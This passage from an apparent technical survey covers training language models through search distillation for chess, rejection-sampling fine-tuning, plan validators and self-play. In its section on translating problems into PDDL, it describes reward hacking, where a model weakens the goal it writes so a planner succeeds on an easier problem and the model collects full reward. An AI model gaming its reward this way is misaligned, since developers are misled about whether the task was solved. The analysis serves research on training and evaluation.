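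A second game score is hard to reconcile with the win rate. It counts a win as one point and a draw as half a point, so it can't be lower than the win rate if both cover the same matches. But it is 39.9% for the model with a 45% win rate, and it is also lower than the win rate in most other rows. The two measures must count different sets of attempts.

The mathematics scores depend on how the researchers measured them. The settings behind the main result scored 36.6 in the main table, but 31.9 on the same six benchmarks when the researchers compared training settings under a different evaluation set-up. That 4.7-point difference is larger than the 2.7 points between the search and the rule bot. The paper is also inconsistent about the training loss. Its method section gives the formula above, but its list of settings gives a blended loss for the main run, and the score fell to 4.0 in a run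 that used the formula alone.

### Letting a language model explain the moves

SPSD's program writes only what it can replay, so it explains little. A language model can explain an engine's choice more fully, but it may make things up. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash a chess puzzle along with Stockfish's best line. They told it to reason as if it didn't know the answer, but to arrive at Stockfish's move. They then trained C1, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 40,000 of these explanations, and afterward with RL on other puzzles.

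C1's accuracy rose from almost zero to 40.9% after SFT and 48.1% after RL. It outscored Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote its training explanations and scored 40.8% without Stockfish's help. C1's answers averaged 178 tokens, compared with 6,418 for Gemini's. But RL lowered C1's score on the hardest puzzles from 26% to 22%. The researchers suspect that the explanations of hard puzzles didn't capture why the moves worked.

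Their smaller tests help show how much of a search to keep. With 8,000 training examples, explanations based on Stockfish's single best line gave a score of about 20%. Supplying several lines lowered the score to 17.6%, and no longer having the writer pretend not to know the answer lowered it to 16.3%. A puzzle has one clearly best move, so extra lines may only distract the writer. They might be more useful in ordinary positions with several good moves.

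Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, went further and let the model build new explanations from ones it had already written. Their model, QUEEN, combines an existing chess network from the Leela project with SmolLM3-3B, a general language model with little knowledge of chess. The chess network plays at a nearly superhuman level without search but can't produce text. New layers connect the two, so the language model can use the chess network's internal state as it writes.

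The researchers first trained these layers on questions whose answers a program could compute, such as which pieces attack a square now or after several more moves. They then fine-tuned the model on about 8,400 explanations written by GPT-5.6-Sol, keeping only those that recommended sound, legal moves.

After that, the model went through seven rounds of the following procedure:

1. The model analyses a position and suggests three moves. If Stockfish judges all three to be bad, its own best move replaces the worst of them.
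2. The model explains each of the three positions that would follow. If one of those explanations recommends a serious mistake, the procedure starts again from that position.
3. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, combines the three explanations into one for the original position. Its instructions forbid it to add any chess analysis of its own.
4. A program finds the first point where the new main line differs from the model's original one. It discards the new explanation if Stockfish rates its move there as worse, or if the move is illegal.
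5. The model trains on the explanations that remain, between 150,000 and 285,000 per round.

The restart in step 2 leads to positions that the model can't yet judge directly but can judge one move later, which is where looking ahead has the most to teach. The procedure resembles the Bellman equation, which computes a position's value from the positions that can follow. In chess,

V(position) = max over moves of −V(next position)

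with a minus sign because the opponent moves next. If the three next positions are worth −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68 pawns to the opponent, the first move is best and the original position is worth +2.25. QUEEN does the same with explanations. The text about the first move becomes the main argument, and the other two supply the reasons for rejecting the alternatives.

QUEEN's estimated rating was 1782 before the first round and 2697 after the last. Bhaskar and colleagues put the median grandmaster at 2730 on the same scale, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general model they tested, at 2201. The ratings after each round were 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697. Each comes from only 32 games, so it could be off by more than 100 points in either direction. Noise could explain the dip in the fifth round, but not the overall gain of 915 points.

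It is harder to determine what the model learned. The Leela network already played well, so part of the gain must come from learning to put its knowledge into words. Without the chess network, or without the question training, the model lost all its games. The researchers point out that QUEEN chose a different move from Leela's preferred one in 53.8% of 1,000 test positions. But they selected positions with at least five moves of nearly equal strength, so QUEEN could choose differently without playing much worse. Stockfish also supplied missing moves, corrected the numerical evaluations and filtered the examples, so QUEEN didn't teach itself chess from the rules as AlphaZero did.

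The explanations improved less than the moves. GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as a judge, scored them from 1 to 5 on three qualities. QUEEN scored 3.51 for its choice of lines to discuss, the same as GPT-5.6-Sol's own explanations, and 4.45 for fluency. It scored only 2.76 for conceptual coherence, which covers whether the chess ideas in the text are true, while Gemini scored 3.30 and GPT-5.6-Sol gave itself 3.61. The judge may favour its own style, but the weakness is also clear in one printed explanation, which describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, although Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

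The filter can't catch such errors because it compares only the moves. An explanation that recommends the right move and calls it a fork will pass even if the move attacks only one piece. The next round trains on the false claim, and the combining model, which must not correct the analysis, can carry it into explanations of other positions. A program could check many of these claims. For the question training, the researchers already had code that lists the attackers of any square, and it could test whether a supposed fork attacks two pieces.

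They also tried a version whose first examples came from a program instead of GPT-5.6-Sol. The program ran a small search, added mistakes that a human player might make, and followed each line far enough to show what was wrong. It described each move with templates based on Stockfish's handwritten evaluation rules, for example that a knight move leaves an enemy pawn undefended. This version started at 2115 and reached 2432, 2476 and 2497 over the next three rounds, ahead of the main version at every stage. Its lead grew from 333 points to 408 in the first round, then shrank to 151 by the third. So the method doesn't need a frontier model for its first examples, though it still needed Stockfish, the chess network and Qwen3.8-27B.

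### Choosing how much to keep

A full copy of a search shows how it reached its conclusion. The student can learn from it to propose a step, test it and go back, and can then do this on new problems without a search program. This works for puzzles such as Countdown and Sudoku, where the text for each step is short. It is less practical for board games. Writing out a Connect Four board takes at least 42 symbols, so the 50 positions of one small SPSD search would take more than 2,000 symbols, even without commentary.

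A summary can draw on a search of any size, but it leaves out the steps of that search. A model trained on the statement that column 4 is better than column 7 has to learn to make that judgement internally, or it will learn only to sound confident. QUEEN's language model can use such judgements from a chess network, unlike the models trained with SPSD, and this may be one reason why it learned so much about choosing moves from summaries.

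A model that writes out future moves may not use them to choose its move. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, studied 14 language models playing four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board. They had GPT-5 convert 9,696 reasoning traces into search trees, then compared formulas for predicting each move from its tree. One formula used the whole tree, and another scored only the positions immediately after each candidate move. The second predicted better for every model they fitted. When only one formula predicted the move correctly, it was the second in 1,236 cases and the first in 512.

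When the researchers removed parts of the reasoning, the models' choice of move again depended mainly on the shallow parts. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but looking further ahead made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for the number of first moves. Among people, however, stronger players of this game look further ahead than weaker ones.

Chen and colleagues tested existing models that hadn't been trained on search records, so their finding may not hold after such training. Still, it suggests starting with summaries that compare several first moves, and adding longer lines only if they change what the model plays. A developer can check whether they do by deleting the predicted replies from the model's reasoning and having it choose again. If the model nearly always makes the same move, it isn't using the replies, even if they are accurate.

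## Keeping the attempts and plans that succeed

A model can supply its own training examples without a search program. The developer filters the model's attempts with a checker, as in the stone game, and fine-tunes the model on the successes. The improved model then makes the next batch of attempts. Researchers call one pass through this cycle *rejection-sampling fine-tuning* (RFT).

### Why this is a form of reinforcement learning

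Fine-tuning on successes looks like imitation, but it pushes the model in the same direction as RL with rewards of 0 and 1. Let p(y) be the probability that the model produces attempt y, and r(y) the reward for it. The expected reward is the sum of p(y)·r(y) over all possible attempts, which here is just the success rate. Its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest, is

average of r(y) · ∇log p(y)

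over attempts that the model samples itself. A failure has a reward of 0, so it drops out. A success contributes ∇log p(y), which is exactly the direction in which SFT moves the model when it trains on y. If the model plays the stone game eight times and wins twice, this gradient adds the two wins' contributions and divides by eight. Fine-tuning on the two wins adds the same contributions and divides by two, so only the size of the step differs.

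*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives this derivation for its own version of the cycle. The match is exact only for the first step, because after that the stored attempts come from an older version of the model. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) works in the other direction, arguing that GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards amounts to supervised learning with positive weights on correct attempts and negative weights on wrong ones.

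If the model solves a problem every time, the filter removes none of its answers. The model then trains on a random sample of its own answers, which on average does not change it, because it already gives those answers with those probabilities.

### STaR and ReST-EM

Zelikman and colleagues started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and a prompt containing a few worked examples. GPT-J wrote one solution to each problem, and the researchers kept those with the right final answer. To limit overfitting, they fine-tuned the original GPT-J in every round instead of the latest version.

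The cycle stalls when the model stops solving new problems, because it trains only on its successes. STaR addresses this by giving the model the correct answer as a hint, asking for reasoning that leads to it, and storing that reasoning without the hint. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples alone, 68.8% after the cycle without hints, and 72.5% with hints. On school mathematics problems, hints raised the final score only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

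Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) applied the cycle to larger models in *Beyond Human Data*. They sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems and 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems. Their method, ReST-EM, leaves out STaR's hints, which in early experiments produced many more solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

In mathematics, their largest model scored 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, so repeating the cycle helped slightly more than taking more samples at the start. In programming, the second round lowered the test score while the score on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting to the smaller set of programming problems. They also found that restarting from the original model was better than continuing from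 the latest version, which did about as well on the programming problems but transferred much less well to another programming benchmark.

### How filtering compares with GRPO

RL methods such as GRPO have since replaced filtering for much of this work. Filtering is still common as preparation for RL, according to *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026). It is also still commonly used to turn a trained model's answers into a dataset, as DeepSeek did for R1.

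Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared filtering with GRPO by training Qwen3-4B-Base on the same 100 counting problems, with 19,200 attempts for each method. The model scored 67.3% before training, 69.6% after filtering and 78.8% after GRPO. On the hardest third of the test problems, GRPO raised the score from 29.0% to 58.0%, while no version of one-round filtering got above 29.7%. Chaudhry tuned the settings for filtering but not for GRPO, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap.

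Part of the gap comes from using old attempts. On a subset of 73 problems, GRPO led by 10.9 points. Three rounds of filtering, with new attempts each time, narrowed that gap by 3.2 points. GRPO also learns from failures, and it sampled new attempts 300 times instead of three. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages, and it covers only one artificial task and one small model.

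### Planning problems and plan validators

In most of these tasks the checker looks only at the final answer. In planning, it can check every step. A planning problem describes a situation, or *state*, as a set of facts. Each action has *preconditions*, which are facts that must hold before it, and *effects*, which are facts that it adds or deletes:

new state = (old state − deleted facts) + added facts

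The goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end of the plan. Researchers usually write planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A *plan validator* such as VAL executes a plan from the starting state, stops at the first action whose preconditions fail, and, if none fail, checks whether the final state meets the goal.

Suppose blocks a, b and c are on a table with nothing on top of them, and a robot's hand is empty. The goal is a tower with a on b and b on c. The hand can pick up a block from the table if it is empty and the block is *clear*, meaning that nothing is on top of it. It can stack the block it holds on any clear block. A model proposes this plan:

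| Step | Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up a | All hold | The hand holds a |
| 2 | Stack a on b | All hold | a is on b, b is no longer clear, the hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up b | Fail: b is not clear | – |
| 4 | Stack b on c | Not reached | – |

VAL would report an unsatisfied precondition in "(pick-up b)" and, in its more detailed mode, advise setting "(clear b)" to true. The message identifies where the plan broke down, but the mistake came earlier, when the model started building from the top. Taking a off b again would satisfy the advice and waste the first two steps. The better correction is to build from the bottom. The resulting training record might contain:

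- **Problem:** a, b and c on the table; goal: a on b, b on c
- **First plan:** pick up a, stack a on b, pick up b, stack b on c
- **Validator's message:** step 3 fails because b is not clear
- **Corrected plan:** pick up b, stack b on c, pick up a, stack a on b
- **Verdict:** valid, goal reached

A simple filter would keep only the problem and the corrected plan. The full record also connects the mistake with its correction.

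The faulty plan comes from *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La and colleagues, 2025), in a sample training text that explains why a different plan fails and then gives these four steps as the correct sequence. Developers should therefore run the validator on any plan that appears in an explanation, as well as on the model's own plans.

### Training on a validator's messages

Verma and colleagues' method, PDDL-Instruct, first trains the model on correct and deliberately faulty plans, with explanations of why each action works or fails. The model then writes its own plans, including the state after every action, and VAL checks them. The researchers train the model on the results and repeat this up to 15 times.

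Each repetition has two stages. In one, the model trains on single steps, with a loss that counts the facts on which its written state differs from the true state. If the model still lists b as clear after stacking a on b, the count is 1. In the other, it trains on whole plans labelled valid or invalid, so PDDL-Instruct, unlike a plain filter, also learns from failed plans.

These are the shares of valid plans that Llama-3-8B, a small open model, produced on 100 test problems per domain:

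| Training | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1% | 11% |
| Explained examples only | 78% | 32% | 23% |
| Both parts, VAL gives only valid or invalid | 89% | 49% | 72% |
| Both parts, VAL gives detailed messages | 94% | 64% | 79% |

Blocksworld problems are about stacking, like the one above. Mystery Blocksworld replaces the terms in those problems with misleading or meaningless names, and Logistics problems are about delivering packages. Detailed messages led to 27 more valid plans out of 300 than bare verdicts did. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but more than half of it came from Mystery Blocksworld.

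Verma and colleagues conclude that the skill generalises across domains, but they don't state which of the three domains, if any, they kept out of training. Their sample training texts are all about Blocksworld. The results therefore show that the model learned to plan in these domains, but they are weak evidence that it can plan in new ones.

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on plans from ten domains, using 4,000 problems from each. The model reached 82.9% on new problems from the same domains but solved none of 500 problems from two unfamiliar domains, Rover and Briefcase. Its plans for the unfamiliar domains mostly respected the preconditions but looped without getting closer to the goal.

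The researchers also trained a version with GRPO and rewards from VAL. The reward was 1 for a plan that reached the goal, 0.1 for a legal plan that missed the goal, −0.1 for a plan with a failed precondition and 0 for unreadable output. Unreadable output therefore scored higher than a plan with one illegal step. The rewards still raised the score on familiar domains from 51.9% to about 80% within half a pass through the data, but the score on the two unfamiliar domains stayed at zero. Ten domains and a very small model may be too little for general planning skill to develop.

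Another approach is to train a model to translate problems from English into PDDL so that a conventional planning program can find the plan. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this without example translations. The model writes the PDDL, predicts whether the planner will succeed, and repairs failed versions using the planner's error messages. It solved 70.8% of problems in four domains from PlanBench, a widely used planning benchmark, while GPT-4o solved 35.5% with an earlier translation method. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) also trains on planner error messages, but begins with supervised examples.

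Translation creates a new way for the model to earn reward without solving the original problem, because the model writes the problem that the planner will solve. In the block example, it could leave "b on c" out of the goal. The planner would then find a valid two-step plan, and the model would earn the full reward for the wrong tower. Zhang and colleagues reported that 66.3% of plans were both successful and faithful to the original text, so about one successful plan in 16 solved a different problem. Their success predictor learns only from the planner's results, so it can't recognise a weakened goal by itself.

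Outside PlanBench, the trained model scored 90% on logic questions, compared with 66% for GPT-4o reasoning step by step, and 48% on trip planning, compared with 16% for GPT-4o with the earlier translation method. This is better evidence of transfer than Verma and colleagues offer, although the model could use the planner during these tests too.

### Where current models stand

PlanBench is now too easy for the best models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four PlanBench problem sets without any help.

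Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, built a much harder test of 360 new problems from eight domains. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, while the new ones have up to 477. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems, compared with 234 for Scorpion Maidu, the best of the three conventional planners tested. GPT-5 solved 205, and GPT-3.5 solved none. When the researchers replaced every name with random characters, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. Results varied by domain, though, and in Rovers Gemini solved 16 of 45 problems while the best planner solved 34. The planners also ran on a single processor core, which takes far less computing power. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores probably understate what the best models can do now.

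In 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan by themselves, and proposed that models suggest plans and outside validators check them. The results from Corrêa and colleagues have made the first claim out of date. The proposal still makes sense, because even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and a model can't guarantee that any particular plan works. Checking a plan also takes far less computation than finding one, because a validator only has to execute the steps once.

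### Easy problems crowd out hard ones

Suppose a model attempts three problems 100 times each, with success rates of 90%, 20% and 1%. The filter keeps about 90, 20 and 1 attempts, so the hardest problem supplies about one example in 111. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) states the general rule that filtering weights each problem by the chance that an attempt at it passes. In Chaudhry's mixed set, hard problems made up 34% of the problems but only 7.5% of the stored examples.

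The usual remedy is to cap the number of examples per problem. Singh and colleagues kept at most ten, which would turn counts of 90, 20 and 1 into 10, 10 and 1. The cap is sensible, but they didn't compare it with an uncapped run, so its benefit is unknown.

Hard problems can also get more attempts. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes giving every problem two attempts, then ten more if it is unsolved, and another hundred if it is still unsolved. For a problem with a 1% success rate, this raises the chance of finding a solution from 2% to 68%. *AdaSTaR* (2025) favours problems that the model has solved less often or not tried recently. False passes make up a larger share of the successes on hard problems, so the extra successes need careful checking.

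*Dynamic Sampling that Adapts* (2025) instead removes problems that the model always or never solves, then keeps the hardest 70% of the rest. Chaudhry tested the first step, and the model scored 2.7 points lower when trained on the filtered set than on the full set. One reason may be that the filter used only eight attempts per problem. It removed 20 hard problems that the model didn't solve in those eight, but the model solved at least 15 of them in the 192 attempts that the training drew on.

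When a model never solves a problem, example solutions have to come from another source. Singh and colleagues found that a smaller model learned more from a larger model's solutions than from its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems. Adding new tasks that are slightly too hard for the model can also help. When Zelikman and colleagues added longer sums partway through training, their model later solved many sums with nine and ten digits, lengths it had never trained on. However, training became less stable.

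### Variety shrinks

Repeated filtering also reduces the variety of methods a model uses to solve problems. Suppose it uses methods A and B equally often, and A works 90% of the time and B 60%. The ratio of A to B among the successes is then 90 to 60, so a model that learns these proportions exactly will use A 60% of the time. Each further round multiplies the ratio by 1.5, so A's share reaches 69% after two rounds, 77% after three and 98% after ten. The average score rises throughout, but by the tenth round the model has almost stopped using B, which may be the only method that works on some hard problems.

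*DIVE* (2025) found that the diversity of correct answers fell over repeated rounds, by 43.8% on the easiest problems and 19.7% on the hardest. Removing duplicates, as Chaudhry did, prevents the model from training on the same text many times, but it leaves differently worded versions of the same method in the dataset.

Gurung and colleagues have the model list different approaches to a problem, then write one solution for each as if it had thought of the approach unprompted. They tested this on programming problems that the original Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved at most twice in 64 attempts. On problems this hard from two outside benchmarks, the model had a 0.9% chance of finding a solution within eight attempts before training. Training with ordinary filtering of 64 attempts per problem raised this to 1.8%. Training with four deliberately different attempts per problem raised it to between 6.7%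 and 7.6%, depending on how the model listed its approaches.

Training only on the wrong solutions from the varied set still gave 5.0% to 5.4%. A failed program may contain the right idea and a small bug, and a filter that accepts only working programs would throw it away. Correct solutions worked better, so checking is still useful. But the result from wrong solutions suggests that on very hard problems, a developer may gain more from asking for new approaches than from collecting more successes.

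### Some successes are luck

A filter that keeps correct answers also keeps lucky guesses, and on CommonsenseQA a guess is right one time in five. Zelikman and colleagues made the model's sampling more random to get more examples, but this produced more correct answers with bad reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. The method is therefore poorly suited to tasks with few possible answers.

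Plans are harder to guess. In the three-block problem, a player who chose randomly among the legal actions would produce the four-step solution about once in 36 tries, and longer plans are even less likely to be found by chance. But the validator checks only the actions, so a bad explanation of a valid plan still enters the training data.

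## Training a model by playing against itself

A planning problem has a fixed difficulty, but an opponent can improve along with the model. A model that plays against a copy of itself wins about half its games at every stage of training, and a win-or-lose reward is most informative at that win rate. TD-Gammon and AlphaZero learned this way, but they produced only moves. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used self-play to train language models that write out their reasoning before each move, then tested whether the models had improved at mathematics and science.

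### One model in both seats

SPIRAL trains a model on two-player *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The same model plays both sides. On each turn, the prompt gives the state of the game and the player's role, and the model writes its reasoning and then a move. At the end, the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Each player's result applies to every turn that player took, including any bad moves by the winner.

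The same network receives the rewards for both the win and the loss, but they don't cancel out because the winner and the loser wrote different texts. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* that the rewards would cancel if a developer scored a single text in both players' positions and put both scores in one GRPO group.

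In many games, one seat is better than the other. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate baseline for each game and each seat, and updates it after every game:

b ← 0.95·b + 0.05·R

A = R − b

Here R is the player's result, b is the baseline and A is the advantage. Training then moves the network in the direction

Σ A · ∇log p(text)

where the sum covers all the turns that the player took.

Suppose the first mover wins 60% of games and loses 40%, so its expected result is +0.2 and the second mover's is −0.2. The advantages are:

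| | Win | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| First mover | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| Second mover | +1.2 | −0.8 |

A win from the worse seat counts for more. (The printed algorithm updates the baseline before subtracting it, which makes all four values 5% smaller.)

If both seats shared one baseline, it would stay near zero, because the two results of every game add up to zero. A win would then count as +1 and a loss as −1 in either seat. The model's outputs would get an average advantage of +0.2 when it moved first and −0.2 when it moved second, so training would reward it for having the better seat. This effect would average out over a very large number of games, since a baseline doesn't change the average direction of training, but in a batch of 128 it adds noise.

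Which player has the advantage can also change during training. Over SPIRAL's three games, the first player's share of self-play wins rose from 42.7% before training to 62.4% at the end, so a baseline measured only at the start would have been wrong later.

### When the model stopped reasoning

Liu and colleagues also trained a model with no baseline, which in a zero-sum game is almost the same as a shared one. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to little more than its move. They call this *thinking collapse*, and they say in one place that it happened within the first 100 updates and in another that it happened after 200 steps. The model's mathematics score fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150. With separate baselines, responses stayed at about 1,300 to 1,500 characters, and the average score on general reasoning rose from 40% to 47%.

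The researchers blame noisy updates, but noise from unequal seats may be only part of the explanation. In the example above, subtracting the right baseline lowers the average squared advantage only from 1 to 0.96. The reduction would be larger in a game where one seat nearly always wins. SPIRAL also did not penalize the model for drifting away from the original model, and its reward did not directly encourage the model to keep writing.

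*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a similar self-play method, did use a drift penalty. Removing the separate baselines made its models worse at most games, but they could still play them. Separate baselines add almost no overhead, so there is little reason to leave them out, but they may not be the only way to prevent a collapse.

### What the models gained outside the games

Liu and colleagues trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (played with three cards) and Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade resources that they value differently. Training ran for 400 steps, which took about 25 hours on eight H100 chips for the smallest model. Of the eight test benchmarks, six covered mathematics, one covered graduate-level science, and one covered many subjects. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on 25,000 games won by a stronger model, Qwen3-32B.

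| Model | Before | SFT on expert games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation for every model. The result for Qwen3-4B-Base was consistent across three runs, and doubling the number of expert games didn't improve the imitating model. But only base models, which had no instruction training, made large gains. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points and the DeepSeek model 1.4. Base models also have the most to gain from learning to finish an answer properly, so some of their improvement may come from that rather than from better reasoning, a doubt that also arose over training on search records.

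Of the three games, Kuhn poker helped most when used alone. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 43.4 after training on poker, 41.3 after tic-tac-toe and 40.0 after negotiation. Training on poker and tic-tac-toe together gave 41.3, which is worse than poker alone. The paper says that the games combine "synergistically", but these scores offer little support for that. Play against Gemini 2.0 Flash on six games, three of them new, provides better evidence. The model trained on all three games won 59.5% on average, while the best single-game specialist won 52.9%. It is hard to tell how much variety matters from only a handful of hand-written games, and *GameSmith* (2026) notes that researchers doing this kind of work identify the supply of games as their bottleneck.

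Ordinary training on mathematics problems took Qwen3-4B-Base to 46.0, slightly higher than self-play did. Adding self-play afterwards raised the score to 48.1.

### Fixed opponents

The researchers repeated the Kuhn poker training against opponents that never changed:

| Opponent during training | Average on the eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No training | 34.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3 | 29.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 33.4 |
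| Itself | 43.4 |

Training against either fixed opponent left the model slightly worse than no training. The model trained against Gemini won none of its games against Gemini at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. The model trained by self-play won between 50% and 52% of its games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model trained against Gemini was exploiting a fixed opponent, while the self-play model was still learning.

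The win rates alone can't show this, because a model that was learning to play poker well would also beat Gemini more and more often, and two copies that had both stopped improving would also split their games evenly. The benchmark scores are stronger evidence, but they have another possible explanation. A model that loses every game at first learns almost nothing from the results, and self-play avoids that problem from the first step.

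Yuan and colleagues also found that training against a fixed opponent produces narrow skills. They trained one model on tic-tac-toe against a search program and another through self-play. On a scale where 100 is optimal play, the search-trained model scored 88.0 at tic-tac-toe when moving first, and the self-play model scored 75.3. At Connect Four, which neither had practised, the search-trained model scored 20.4 and the self-play model 30.7. The tic-tac-toe test included the program that the search-trained model had practised against, so familiarity may explain some of its lead. A model trained on Kuhn poker against a perfect player scored exactly zero on all five other games, which looks more like the result of illegal moves than of poor strategy.

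*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on three games, including Werewolves, in which some players hide their role. The model controlled one player, frozen earlier copies of it controlled its teammates, and a fixed model, Gemma-3-27B, controlled the other team. Qwen's win rate against Gemma rose from 56.7% to 81.1% on the training games and from 39.7% to 54.4% on three new games. A version trained by self-play reached 68.6% and 42.8% after 40 steps, then collapsed into producing endless text at around step 90.

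The tests against Gemma favour the model that trained against it, but that model also improved against an opponent it had not faced in training, from 46.4% to 57.2% on the training games. Its gains on new games were less reliable, and a second run of the same training had lost them by step 180. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found that models did not reliably learn this kind of game from final results alone.

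Much of the disagreement may come from how strong each fixed opponent was relative to the model. The model trained by He and colleagues already won more than half its training games against Gemma when RL began, whereas SPIRAL's model initially lost every game to Gemini. A fixed opponent can probably work if it is well matched to the model, and a developer could replace it with a stronger one once the model wins most of the time.

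### Which habits carried over

To find out why poker might help with mathematics, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for recurring habits in 290 games of Kuhn poker and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Three habits appeared in both. Late in training, they were this common:

| Habit | Share of games | Share of mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Going through cases one by one | 72% | 71% |
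| Calculating expected values | 78% | 28% |
| Recognising patterns | 35% | 45% |

The paper treats these figures as evidence that the habits transferred from games to mathematics, but similar percentages don't show that one caused the other, and case analysis is common in mathematics anyway. The 28% figure is also suspiciously high. Few competition problems call for expected values, so GPT-4.1 may have applied the label loosely. A better test would compare models trained on different games, to see whether training on poker leads to more expected-value calculations in mathematics than training on tic-tac-toe.

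One example in the paper follows a single problem through training, which asks for several cosmic ages, each rounded to the nearest power of ten. The early solution runs the cases together and gives 14 billion years for the age of the universe. The final solution has a heading for each case and correctly gives 10 billion. But its other two answers are 20 minutes and 400,000 years, neither of which is a power of ten, although the paper marks every case as solved. The model had clearly learned to lay out a case analysis, but it is harder to tell from this example whether it had learned to reason better.

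### Adding a game that both players win

Every game in SPIRAL is competitive. MARSHAL adds a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and must give each other useful hints. Each card played successfully earns both players a point.

Because players earn points during the game, Yuan and colleagues credit each turn with the rewards from that turn onwards, minus the average for that seat. If a player's four turns bring 0, 1, 0 and 1 points, the remaining rewards are 2, 2, 1 and 1, which average 1.5. The first two turns therefore get +0.5 and the last two −0.5. The early turns get more credit partly because more of the game was left, so a milder form of the seat problem remains.

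The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, which already had reasoning training, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and the small Hanabi. They then tested it alone and in two systems that use several copies of a model. In one, called MAD, the copies debate an answer, and in the other, AutoGen, they work on it together. These are the averages over seven benchmarks:

| Setting | Before | SPIRAL | MARSHAL |
|---|---|---|---|
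| Alone | 60.7 | 63.8 | 62.8 |
| Debate | 72.5 | 73.4 | 76.0 |
| Working together | 79.1 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

MARSHAL's advantage over SPIRAL appears only when several copies of the model interact. Training without Hanabi, a cooperative game, lowered the cooperation score from 82.2 to 80.3 but the debate score only from 76.0 to 75.2, as we would expect if cooperation has to be practised separately. However, the differences are small and depend partly on very short tests, such as AIME, where the paper's headline gain of 10 points amounts to three questions out of 30.

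In the Hanabi tests, as in training, the model played with itself, so its high scores don't show that it would cooperate well with a person or a different model. Two copies of a model can develop private conventions, such as a hint that means "play your oldest card", that would confuse any other partner.

### Why beating yourself isn't enough

Suppose two copies of a model play rock-paper-scissors, each choosing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. They win equally often, but an opponent who always plays paper would win 50% of games against either copy and lose 25%. Game theorists measure this weakness as *exploitability*, the amount an opponent could gain against a strategy by playing the best possible replies. It is zero only at an equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, both players are at equilibrium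 when they choose each move a third of the time.

Suppose two copies of a model play rock-paper-scissors and both favor rock. Training would make them play more paper, since paper beats rock, then more scissors, then more rock again. Savcı explains in *GARIP* (2026) that simple self-play can circle the equilibrium forever. The average of all the versions approaches the equilibrium, but a developer normally keeps only the latest version. The copies' win rate against each other stays at about 50% throughout, so it can't reveal the problem.

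One remedy is for the model to also play against its earlier versions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes *fictitious self-play*, which picks opponents with equal probability from all past versions and so wastes many games on weak ones. A prioritised form picks opponents based on the model's win rate against each. For example, if the model beats three old versions 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, and the developer weights each version by the model's chance of not winning, the model would play them in 7%, 36% and 57% of games.

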